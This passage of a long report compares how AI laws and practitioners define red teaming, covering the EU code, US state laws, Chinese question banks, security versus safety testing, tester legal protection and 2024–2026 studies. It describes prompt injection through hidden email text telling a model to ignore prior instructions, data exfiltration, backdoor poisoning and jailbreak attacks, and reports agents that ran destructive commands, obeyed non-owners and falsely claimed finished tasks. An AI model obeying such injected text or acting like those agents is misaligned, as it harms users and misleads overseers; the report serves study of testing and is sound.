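Signatories may also go without outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that already counts as safe. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that does not materially raise the risk. The signatory must also not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any change in its design or safeguards that would raise the risk. Fixed tests can therefore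 help a company avoid outside testing, although the code does not let them replace open-ended testing.

After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards, unless this exemption applies. If evaluators stay within the stated conditions, signatories promise not to retaliate against them legally or technically, and cannot normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Geiger and Chopra had complained that Executive Order 14110 did nothing for independent researchers, who get more from the code.

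The AI Office receives a detailed report on each model before release. The report must contain all relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It must also explain how the testers ran and scored each evaluation, how they elicited the model's capabilities, and what access and resources they had. The reporting duty under the US order did not itself require such details of method and access. Companies publish a summary for the public only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

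### Assessments and audits in three US states

California's SB 53 was the first US state law on the safety of the most advanced models. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), contains neither "red teaming" nor "adversarial testing". It instead uses "assessment", which it does not define.

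The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they approach ten subjects, including how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they use third parties to assess risks and the measures against them. For each new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They can include these summaries in a system card.

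The law therefore has many requirements about disclosure and almost none about testing methods. A company could hire hackers for six months or run a benchmark overnight, and describe either as its approach in the framework. The text comes closest to addressing adversarial testing in its definition of a critical safety incident. A model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls can trigger a report, but not if it does so during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception was evidently meant to avoid punishing companies for running such tests.

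Red teaming can still become a legal duty in California, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If its framework promises red teaming before every release and the company skips it, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The law does not define what such a promise means, so a court would have to look at the company's own words. Because a vague promise is easier to keep, companies have a reason to leave the testers, time and target unspecified.

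The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A company that called 500 scripted questions "extensive red teaming" would risk violating this prohibition. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the range of published definitions would help the company argue that its description was reasonable.

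New York's RAISE Act follows much the same template. The governor signed the original Act in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Assembly's text of the rewrite, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also uses "assessments" throughout and omits both testing terms.

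New York's law differs from California's in three ways. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which makes a one-line reference to red teaming harder to defend. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's financial services department may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York could eventually require developers to disclose testers' hours and access without amending the Act.

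Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires an independent annual audit of compliance under SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company met the law's requirements on frameworks, assessments and disclosure, and how good its internal controls are. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any material deviations, but the audit provisions don't require the auditor to test the model or even prompt it. If the framework promises red teaming, the auditor can find out whether it took place, but judging its quality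 is left to the auditor's discretion. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send one to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

### Defences in Colorado and Texas

Laws in Colorado and Texas mention red teaming by name, but as a defence. A company that finds its own violation through testing may escape liability for it. This is meant to remove the common worry that looking for problems creates evidence against the company.

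Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, deals with discrimination by AI systems that influence important decisions such as hiring and lending. It gives a defence to a company that discovers and cures a violation through user feedback, internal review, or "adversarial testing or red teaming", as NIST defines or uses those terms. The company must also follow a recognised risk management framework.

The reference to NIST is less precise than it looks, because the agency's cybersecurity glossary, its generative AI profile and its draft guidance on misuse use "red teaming" for different activities. Only the profile's meaning is of much use to a company looking for discrimination. The company could reasonably rely on that meaning, because the Colorado text covers terms as NIST "used" them as well as defined them. NIST could also change the scope of the defence by publishing a new document, without a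 vote in Colorado.

Colorado's legislature postponed the Act's start from February to 30 June 2026 while a dispute over rewriting it continued. The 2024 wording shows how legislators borrowed NIST's meaning, but the defence may no longer exist in that form.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits, among other things, developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. It provides a defence for a violation that the company discovers through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The word "including" means that any testing qualifies, so Texas courts may never need to decide what red teaming is.

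### China, South Korea and the ISO/IEC project

Chinese regulators require providers of public generative AI services to pass a security assessment before they register. A technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003, February 2024), describes how to conduct the assessment and lists 31 security risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination, privacy infringement and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

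Under the 2024 document, the provider builds question banks and tests the service on samples from them. The main bank needs at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. A second bank contains at least 500 questions that the service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300. A third contains at least 500 questions that the service should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and geography, and the service may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of 300.

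The last of these figures has no equivalent in the Western texts. A provider cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything, because the chatbot would then fail the third bank despite a perfect score on the second. One obvious weakness of the method is that the provider, or an assessor it hires, runs the tests, and the provider normally knows what its own question bank contains. As with the 500 malware requests in the chatbot example, testers don't have to reword a question that the service refuses.

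South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of systems above a computing threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to manage safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The Act does not prescribe red teaming or any other method. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

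The only project here specifically about red teaming is a standard being drafted by the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. It is part 7 of ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI, and was still under development in 2025. ISO standards are voluntary, but this one could have legal effects once it is published. The frameworks in California, New York and Illinois must describe how a developer incorporates international standards, so companies there would have to explain how they handle this one.

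### The texts side by side

| Text | Term used | Definition | Who must test | What they test | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and Annex XI | Adversarial testing, with red teaming as an example | None | The provider, using staff or outsiders | The model, for systemic risks | The AI Office, in confidence |
| European Commission Code of Practice | Red-teaming; adversarial testing; adversarial pressure | None | Signatories and, normally, independent evaluators | The model's abilities and tendencies, its safeguards and, separately, the company's security | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary |
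| California SB 53 | Assessment | None | Large developers, as their own frameworks provide | Dangerous capabilities and measures against them | The public, in summary; the state receives summaries on internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Assessment | None | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Assessment; audit | None for testing | As in California; an independent auditor checks compliance | As in California; the audit covers the company's conduct | The public, in summary and through a redacted audit report |
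| Colorado AI Act, 2024 text | Adversarial testing or red teaming | NIST's, as "defined or used" | Nobody; testing supports a defence | Systems that may discriminate | The attorney general, if the company uses the defence |
| Texas AI governance act | Testing, including adversarial or red-team testing | None | Nobody; testing supports a defence | Anything that may violate the act | The attorney general, if the company uses the defence |
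| Chinese generative AI standard | Security assessment with question banks | Numbers of questions and pass rates | The provider or a hired assessor | Answers and refusals of the service | The regulator, at registration |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Risk identification and assessment | None | Developers above the computing threshold | Risks over the system's life | The science ministry |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red teaming | In draft in 2025 | Nobody; the standard is voluntary | AI systems | Not a legal reporting scheme |

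### One fixed question set under each text

The company in the earlier example ran a script with 500 requests for malware, and its chatbot refused 490 of them. Suppose this was the company's only test before release and it sells the chatbot everywhere these texts apply. Suppose also that training its model took more than 10^26 operations and that its revenue exceeds $500 million.

In the EU, the company has almost certainly not complied with Article 55. Its script never reacted to a refusal, which weakens the argument it could make that a request for ransomware is adversarial because a criminal would make it. The script also covered only one topic, so the company learned nothing about biological weapons, loss of control or manipulation. Even a generous regulator would find most of the systemic risks untested.

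The failure is easier to show under the Code of Practice. The company did no open-ended testing, did not try to elicit the model's best performance and did not stress-test the safeguards. It should also have sought independent evaluators, unless the model qualified for the exemption. Even with the exemption, the company would fall short, because it would still have to evaluate the model itself and a refusal rate does not measure ability. If it had never signed the code, it would have to persuade the Commission that 500 questions were an adequate alternative.

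In California, whether scripted refusal tests are enough depends on the company's published framework. If the framework describes such tests and covers the ten required subjects, the company may have complied, provided it also kept its other commitments in the framework and published accurate summaries. If the framework promises red teaming, the company is open to a claim of noncompliance, though it could cite Executive Order 14110's broad definition and argue that it meant a structured search for flaws. The position in New York will be similar from January 2027, but harder for the company because its framework must describe its practice in detail. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor would compare the script with the framework and might well report substantial compliance, because the law sets no minimum standard of testing for the auditor to apply.

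The Colorado defence would not protect this company, because its 500 questions were about malware and the 2024 Act is about discrimination. If the script had instead used the 2,000 pairs of job applications and uncovered a bias that the company then fixed, the company's claim to have red-teamed would depend on the broad usage of the term in NIST's generative AI profile. The Texas defence is simpler, because a scripted test counts as testing and the defence would cover a violation that the test revealed.

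The company's test is the right kind only for China, and even there it is too small. The main question bank alone needs 2,000 questions, and the company has 500, all on one topic. Its 98 percent refusal rate would clear the 95 percent mark if the questions came from the required categories, but the company never checked whether the chatbot also refuses harmless questions. With a larger bank, three samples and the right scores, it could meet this part of the Chinese assessment without anyone having tried to break the product. In South Korea, the company would have to convince the ministry that a single refusal test amounts to assessing risk throughout the system's life. The Act does not forbid that argument, but one overnight run before launch seems unlikely to cover the months after it.

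## Attacks on the system versus harmful outputs

The US state laws let each company decide what its testers look for, and professional AI red teamers disagree about what that should be. Security red teaming imitates an attacker who wants to steal from a system or take control of it. Safety red teaming looks for outputs that hurt people, including answers an ordinary user gets by accident. CSET made much the same distinction in 2023, describing AI security as defending systems against malicious actors and AI safety as reducing harm from misuse or malfunction. One team can do both, as Microsoft's does, but it needs people with very different training.

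### Attacking the system

Some attackers want to steal the model. Its weights are computer files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, out of reach of the developer's filters and account bans. A red team tests for this by trying to reach the files, for instance with an employee's stolen login. Other attackers want to change the model, which they can do by slipping material into its training data (poisoning), perhaps to create a backdoor that makes the model behave in a chosen way whenever its input contains a particular word or other trigger. According to CSET, Google's published account of its AI red team covers theft and backdoors and goes well beyond attacks made through prompts.

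Prompt injection hijacks a finished product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could work against an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden text that tells the model to ignore earlier instructions and output a malicious link. When the user asks for a summary, the model processes the request and the message together and often fails to distinguish the user's request from the scammer's instructions. The link then appears in the summary, where the user has reason to trust it.

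The same technique can extract data. In one real operation, a Microsoft team used prompt injections in a language that is scarce in training data to identify a product's internal functions. The team then used a hidden prompt injection to get the product to write a script that called those functions. Running the script sent out private user data.

In this kind of work, testers attack the whole product, including the databases and servers around the model. They need the skills of a web or network security specialist and some skill at wording prompts, but rarely advanced mathematics. Some academic attacks use a model's internals to calculate which input will produce the output the attacker wants. Most commercial products don't give that much access, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work just as well.

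A finding usually consists of a weakness and the steps to exploit it. For example, Microsoft's red team tested a service that used generative AI to process video and found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the server to send requests to internal addresses outsiders cannot reach. The service's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The red team only identifies risks, and product teams fix them. The fix here was clear because the fault lay in ordinary software rather than the AI model.

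### Looking for harmful outputs

Safety testers concentrate on what the model produces. In one Microsoft case study, they held long conversations with a chatbot while playing a user in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative or said they intended to self-harm. In another, they gave an image generator prompts about people at work, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand to see whether the bosses were mostly men.

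Knowledge of malware does not help testers judge whether a model's reply is harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues were working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for conversations with users in distress, because testers first had to know which replies were risky. They found that a second AI model can judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. Judging harm also depends on language and politics, since a harmless joke in one country may be a serious insult in another.

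The work also exposes testers to the outputs they elicit. One interviewee told Ren and colleagues that managers at her company had gradually shifted the checking of AI-generated pornography to women after men on the team asked for other work or left. Most companies in that study offered testers no formal psychological support.

Deciding what counts as a finding is harder with harmful outputs than in security work. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that after a prompt has produced a harmful answer, testers may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked, or whether the answer really is harmful, which can be a matter of opinion. They consider most traditional security flaws reproducible, explainable, and easy to rate for severity.

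Fixing harmful outputs is also less certain. The people who train the model often have to do it, and they can make a bad answer rarer without being able to show that they have removed it. Microsoft put its small Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of red teaming and further training. A new round may also find problems that the last fix introduced.

### One leaked customer record

A furniture shop's support chatbot shows how the two approaches treat the same flaw. Suppose the chatbot can look up any customer's name, address, date of birth and orders. A user asks about another customer, Carlos, and the chatbot gives his date of birth. In *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers*, the security consultant Luke Stephens uses nearly the same request to show how little technical knowledge such an attack can require.

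A security tester would act as a thief with an ordinary customer account. After getting one record, the tester would try to get a thousand more, and would discover that the lookup tool accepts any customer number without checking who is logged in. The tester would report to the engineers who run the database that anyone with an account can copy the whole customer list, and the engineers would make the tool return only the logged-in customer's record. The wording of a request would then no longer matter, because the model would never receive other customers' data.

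A safety tester would more likely play a customer who asks where her sofa is and gets the address of another woman with the same name. That disclosure could put the other woman in danger, for instance if she is hiding from a violent former partner. To learn how often it happens, the tester repeats the conversation 50 times and sees the wrong address in seven. This finding may go to the people who write the chatbot's instructions or train the model. They might make the chatbot ask for an order number first, add a classifier that blocks addresses, and get the rate down to 1 percent.

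That repair would help honest customers a good deal but do little to stop a thief. If each attempt is independent, a thief who asks 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one record. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model will output any private information in its input whenever the input also includes untrusted material. Following that advice, the shop should restrict the lookup tool no matter which tester reports the leak.

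But the safety tester would still have problems to look for. If a couple shared an account, the chatbot might tell one of them about a present or a pregnancy test that the other had ordered, even though the login had passed the tool's check. The chatbot might also invent a date of birth for Carlos. A security tester would probably discard that result because no data leaked, while a safety tester would report it because somebody may act on it.

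### Where practitioners draw the line

Microsoft's AI red team began with security testing and later widened its scope. The company set it up in 2018 to look for traditional vulnerabilities and ways to fool older AI models. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, and a growing share of those operations tested for harmful content. It describes each test by the system, the person the team imitates, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. That person may be a scammer or a typical chatbot user, because the team does not assume harmful intent.

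This breadth is hard to reconcile with other parts of the same paper. In their introduction, Bullwinkel and colleagues put "emulating real-world attacks against end-to-end systems" at the core of AI red teaming, which hardly describes a conversation with a grieving user. Their write-up of the distress tests also lists "Defense Evasion", a heading borrowed from a catalogue of attacks, among the user's tactics, although a distressed person isn't trying to evade anything.

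HackerOne, a vendor that runs bug bounties, has published a much narrower definition. In an article on its website, Stephens writes that AI red teaming means people attacking real applications that include AI to find security weaknesses. He excludes attempts to get past a model's refusals and tests of whether "a standalone model follows ethical rules", which he assigns to AI safety research. Of Microsoft's five case studies, only the video service clearly meets this definition. Stephens runs a security consultancy, and the article ends by encouraging readers to buy this kind of testing. He claims the experts agree with his definition, but he cites a conversation with one of them, a hacker known as Rez0, and a poll on X that he says settled nothing.

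Ren and colleagues found that whether testers in China saw red teaming mainly as a security attack tended to depend on their employer. Unlike the outsourced testers who compared themselves to hackers, one who worked inside a technology company said he was "not here just to attack or steal information" and wanted to see how both systems and users reacted. Only two interviewees worked at outsourcing firms, so the evidence about outsourced testers is thin. The researchers also excluded two people who red-teamed AI for textile factories, because they looked for faulty cloth rather than harm to users. With participants selected this way, the study can't show how common the security view is.

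The interviews also suggest that the work is not always split between one team that finds flaws and another that repairs them. Some testers did both. A security flaw can also go unrepaired even when it is reproducible and easy to explain. One outsourced tester described breaking into a weather forecasting service and pausing the sensors linked to its AI system. The defenders could not fix the flaw because it lay in the system's basic design, and the managers ordered the attacks to stop.

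Some academic writers accept both views. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) traces AI red teaming to both software testing and cybersecurity and presents it as combining the best of the two.

### The DEF CON contest

The disagreement became public in August 2023 at the DEF CON conference, where the White House co-hosted a "Generative AI Red Team" contest. Thousands of people signed up to test eight language models from different companies. The challenges included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem and getting one to reveal a fake credit card number.

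Experts cited by CSET likened this kind of prompting to stress testing, in which engineers feed a program extreme or unexpected inputs to see where it stops working. The comparison fits the maths challenge well. A participant typed into the only box available until the model made a mistake, without having to break in or avoid defenders, and it is hard to think of an enemy who would benefit from a wrong sum. The comparison fits the credit card challenge less well, because extracting a card number is something a thief would do.

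The contest did not address AI systems that don't take written prompts. Some organisers acknowledged that their use of "red-teaming" was ambiguous. CSET still thought the contest was a great way to teach the public why AI needs testing, and hoped future contests would let participants hack the systems themselves.

### Whether red teaming needs an adversary

The best argument for requiring an adversary in the definition of red teaming is that the borrowed term implies an established standard of rigour, so using it more loosely can give readers a false sense of assurance. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that people who probe a language model for harmful outputs are exploring the harm it might do, not measuring how ready it is to resist hostile inputs. The paper also argues that security threat modelling is generally unsuited to measuring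 hazards and harm to people.

Specifying an adversary also limits the scope of a test. If testers imitate a thief with one customer account and a week to work, they have a goal, limited resources, and a reasonable point at which to stop. Imitating "an ordinary user" doesn't set these limits, because ordinary users want thousands of different things.

However, a team that imitates only attackers will miss the harm that people run into by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it unintentionally than when someone deliberately seeks it, yet most AI safety research assumes bad intentions. This shows that someone should test for accidental harm, but not that the testing should be called red teaming. Stephens could accept this argument and still leave the testing to safety researchers.

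Much of the dispute arises because "adversary" can mean either the tester or the character the tester plays. In the distress conversations, the character is harmless, but the tester is looking for the point where the chatbot fails. This makes them adversarial testing in the sense that matters for finding flaws, unlike replaying typical conversations and reporting the average result. The image test is a less clear case. Someone chose the prompts because they might bring out a bias, which is an adversarial choice, but the 50 repetitions that followed were measurement, though not of typical use.

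Red teaming doesn't require an imaginary enemy, but if the tester isn't trying to make the product fail either, "testing" is a better word. Executive Order 14110 did not require testers to try to make the product fail. The role a tester plays still limits what a company can conclude. If a shop's chatbot gives no wrong addresses to 50 testers posing as confused customers, the shop has learned something about how the chatbot handles confused customers but almost nothing about how it handles thieves.

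### Legal protection for testers

In the United States, the difference between a security flaw and a harmful output can affect a tester's legal position. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software, but security researchers have an exemption. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking, and since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under it.

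Some testing for harmful outputs may not count as "security" research. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page describes good-faith security research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability". The tester who obtains Carlos's date of birth fits that description, but one who shows that the same chatbot gives worse advice to customers with foreign names may not. Geiger and Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law raised this problem when the Biden order came out in 2023.

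Researchers then asked the US Copyright Office, which reviews DMCA exemptions every three years, for a new exemption covering research into the "trustworthiness" of AI. In an August 2024 letter, the Hacking Policy Council listed controls that these researchers had run into, including prompt filters and limits on how fast an account can send prompts. HackerOne (2024) told the Office that the security exemption might not protect people who uncover bias and discrimination. The company therefore wants legal protection for work that, on its website, it does not count as red teaming. The two positions are compatible, because legal protection need not depend on what the work is called.

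In October 2024, the Copyright Office refused to exempt AI security research from section 1201 of the DMCA (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*). According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address those difficulties. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency had supported an exemption.

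On balance, the refusal helped testers because of the reasons given for it. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, Geiger and Chopra report that the Office did not think three common techniques violated section 1201: jailbreaks and prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around rate limits. Most of what happened at DEF CON would count as jailbreaks or prompt injection. However, someone who breaks encryption to study bias probably still violates the section, and the Office's view does not settle what counts as hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

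It also does not stop a company from closing a tester's account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises a study of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Some companies suspended people who reported flaws. In October 2025, HackerOne (2025) was still asking the White House science office to work with the Justice Department on clear protections for AI testers.

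In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced a "Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor". Companies that adopt it authorise good-faith testing and promise not to take legal action over it. CyberScoop reported that the framework extends to AI safety and unintended behaviour, so it could cover the tester who looks for bias. It binds only the organisations that adopt it, so if the furniture shop signed up and its model supplier did not, the tester would have a promise from the shop alone. The EU's code of practice gives independent evaluators a similar promise from its signatories, again only on stated conditions.

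The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next review of DMCA exemptions. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, it intends to recommend keeping every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, which it will examine again. The security research exemption, which the computer scientist Specter petitioned to renew, should therefore last until October 2030. The Office has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, and supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit their first comments.

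## Open-ended search versus testing for named harms

The safety tester at the furniture shop came across another customer's address while searching for failures, then repeated the conversation 50 times to measure how often it happened. Many published exercises called red teaming do only one of these. Some ask testers to find anything bad, while others name the harm in advance and have testers try to produce it. An open-ended search can show that a failure exists, including one that nobody foresaw. A test for a named harm can also estimate how often the failure occurs.

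### What a finding proves

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an open-ended exercise in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks with AI agents (language models that can act through software) in a live laboratory environment. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, a file system, a command line and a lasting memory. The researchers sometimes behaved like ordinary users and sometimes like attackers, and wrote up eleven case studies. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

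Eleven cases are enough to prove that such failures happen, which is all the researchers claim. Readers can't work out how often they happen, because the researchers chose the cases as representative and described only some of their failed attempts. But the exercise found failures that a list written beforehand could easily have left out, such as the false reports of finished work.

Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and accept that it can reveal "unknown unknowns". Their criticism of the field's statistics does not apply to it, because it involves no claim to have measured anything. To measure something, testers have to decide what counts as a failure, which population of requests their sample represents, and what the attacker may do. Without those decisions, the share of attacks that succeed has no clear meaning.

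Even a proper measurement can support only modest conclusions. The furniture shop's 50 conversations produced seven wrong addresses, a rate of 14 percent, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 7 and 26 percent. The result also applies to only one conversation with one wording. It doesn't measure what share of all the shop's customers see a stranger's address, since most of them ask about other things.

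Testing for a named harm has its clearest advantage over open-ended search when testers find nothing. Suppose 300 independent repetitions produce no wrong address. A failure with a true rate of 1 percent would appear at least once in 300 attempts about 95 percent of the time, so the shop can be fairly confident that the rate for this conversation is below 1 percent. If twenty people search freely for two weeks and never see a wrong address, the shop can't make that calculation, because nobody knows how many of their conversations could have produced one.

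Testers who look for a named harm learn only about that harm. Someone counting addresses, for example, may not write down that the chatbot recommended a cot the shop had recalled.

### Six exercises and 104 papers in 2024

Feffer and colleagues documented both approaches in a 2024 survey, which shows the field as it was then. They compared six exercises, covering Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at the DEF CON contest. The survey drew on published reports and news stories, so it leaves out whatever the companies kept private.

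The six exercises differed widely in purpose. One of Anthropic's exercises investigated risks to national security. Broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common, partly because developers knew they could not identify every way a model might fail and hoped that loose instructions would produce varied results. Some early work on Bing Chat was called red teaming, although its main aim was to learn what the underlying model could do.

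The three types of team had very different resources:

- Hand-picked specialists worked with few limits on time or computing power. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release.
- Crowdworkers and visitors to a live event had about 30 to 50 minutes per task.
- Language models attacked other models, with limits set mainly by the number of prompts and the available computing power.

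Time limits undermined open-ended testing, because some testers kept returning to easy targets and may have left harder areas untested. Automated testing was also restricted, because the classifiers that identified offensive answers were trained on existing datasets that covered only certain kinds of offence. New kinds of harmful answers could therefore go uncounted.

Feffer and colleagues described a trade-off in which precise instructions steer testers towards whatever the organisers already worry about, while vague ones may yield findings with little bearing on real use. They did not conclude that developers should always name the harm, and they noted that none of the six exercises had given a crowd open instructions and plenty of time. They also conceded that in every exercise red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, though none of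 these discoveries led a developer to withhold the model.

In the other half of the survey, Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk they tested for. They called a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about what it is or how much it matters, as they do about hate speech. They called it "consentive" if people agree that a properly working model should never produce the output, such as leaked private data or material for a phishing attack. They counted 69 papers on dissentive risks, 19 on consentive risks, 14 on both and 2 on neither. They thought researchers were putting too much effort into outputs that may be acceptable in some contexts and neglecting outputs that are never acceptable.

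The imbalance is probably real, but the count may exaggerate it. Feffer and colleagues searched for papers on jailbreaks as well as red teaming, and they classed requests for bomb-making instructions as contested because the information is available elsewhere. They note that researchers often use the bomb question only because developers have said their models should refuse it. When a model answers, the paper may be about the failure of the safeguard, which few people would dispute.

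The distinction matters for measurement because testers can count harms more easily when people agree on what qualifies. They can check whether a leaked card number belongs to a real customer, but the measured rate of hate speech depends on who does the scoring. *STAR*, for which researchers at Google collected 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, reports that annotators who belonged to the group under attack judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for other annotators. Open-ended searches face the same disagreement, but it matters less there because readers can judge published examples for themselves.

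### The 2026 study of instructions

Two years later, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 on software. They found that the instructions given to testers, and the settings in which they were used, varied in thirteen ways. Four concern the text itself: how specific it is about the risk area, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines the harm. The rest concern the testers' expertise, the target and how testers reach it, the rules of conduct, the testers' role, the method of evaluation, the required format, limits on time and other resources, whether people work at the same time, and their incentives. Two exercises that test the same system for the same harm might differ in almost all of these ways.

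For an experiment, the researchers then took the instructions from five real exercises for human testers, which came from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added a request for instructions for making the poison ricin.

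The same language model then wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with PAIR, a published method in which a model keeps rewriting an attack in response to the target's answers. Of the 22,500 attacks across five target models with publicly available weights, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each answer from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counting as a success. The table gives the success rates across all five targets.

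| Property of the instructions | Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Broad | 18.3% |
| | Medium | 16.1% |
| | Narrow | 17.3% |
| Length | Short | 18.0% |
| | Medium | 14.9% |
| | Long | 19.2% |
| Examples of harm | Given | 21.7% |
| | Not given | 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | Given | 15.1% |
| | Not given | 18.7% |

The averages for specificity hide differences between types of harm. The attack success rate for harm to autonomy fell from 19.2 percent with the broadest instructions to 15.3 percent with the narrowest, and the rate for physical harm fell from 14.6 to 12.5 percent. Only psychological harm rebounded, falling from 20.7 percent at the broad level to 16.0 percent in the middle, then rising to 22.7 percent at the narrow level. Against one target, GLM-5.2, 13.9 percent of attacks from the broad instructions on physical harm succeeded, compared with only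 about 5 percent of those from the two narrower versions. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a notorious danger such as ricin triggers refusals that a vaguer request avoids.

Length predicted success better than any other property. The researchers tentatively suggest that a short text leaves the attacking model free to use what it already knows, a long one gives it material for a pretext, and a medium-length one restricts it without helping much. They also suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, whereas a definition draws a boundary and may prompt a refusal.

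The largest of these differences, the one for examples, is only about seven percentage points. Feffer and colleagues compared the effect of the instructions with that of the choice of target model. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17 percent success rate to roughly 20 and 21 percent, respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test.

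That conclusion depends heavily on the five targets, which had similar weaknesses. The researchers also tried the attacks on an unnamed proprietary frontier model. Adding it to the sample did not change the direction of the instructions' effects, but the typical difference between targets grew to a factor of about 5.7 in the odds. On the frontier model alone, length had no detectable effect. The wording of instructions may therefore matter a good deal when a company compares two similar models, and much less when one has far better safeguards.

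The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than that on specificity. The researchers varied the harm and the level of detail, but they only recorded length, examples and definitions after the rewriting. Of the five original texts, only Anthropic's and the UK institute's gave examples, and only Meta's and the UK institute's defined the harm, so some other feature of these texts could account for the difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a frontier model as the attacker, neither property had a statistically significant effect until they removed the control for the choice of text. One model judged success throughout, and another judge might have given quite different figures.

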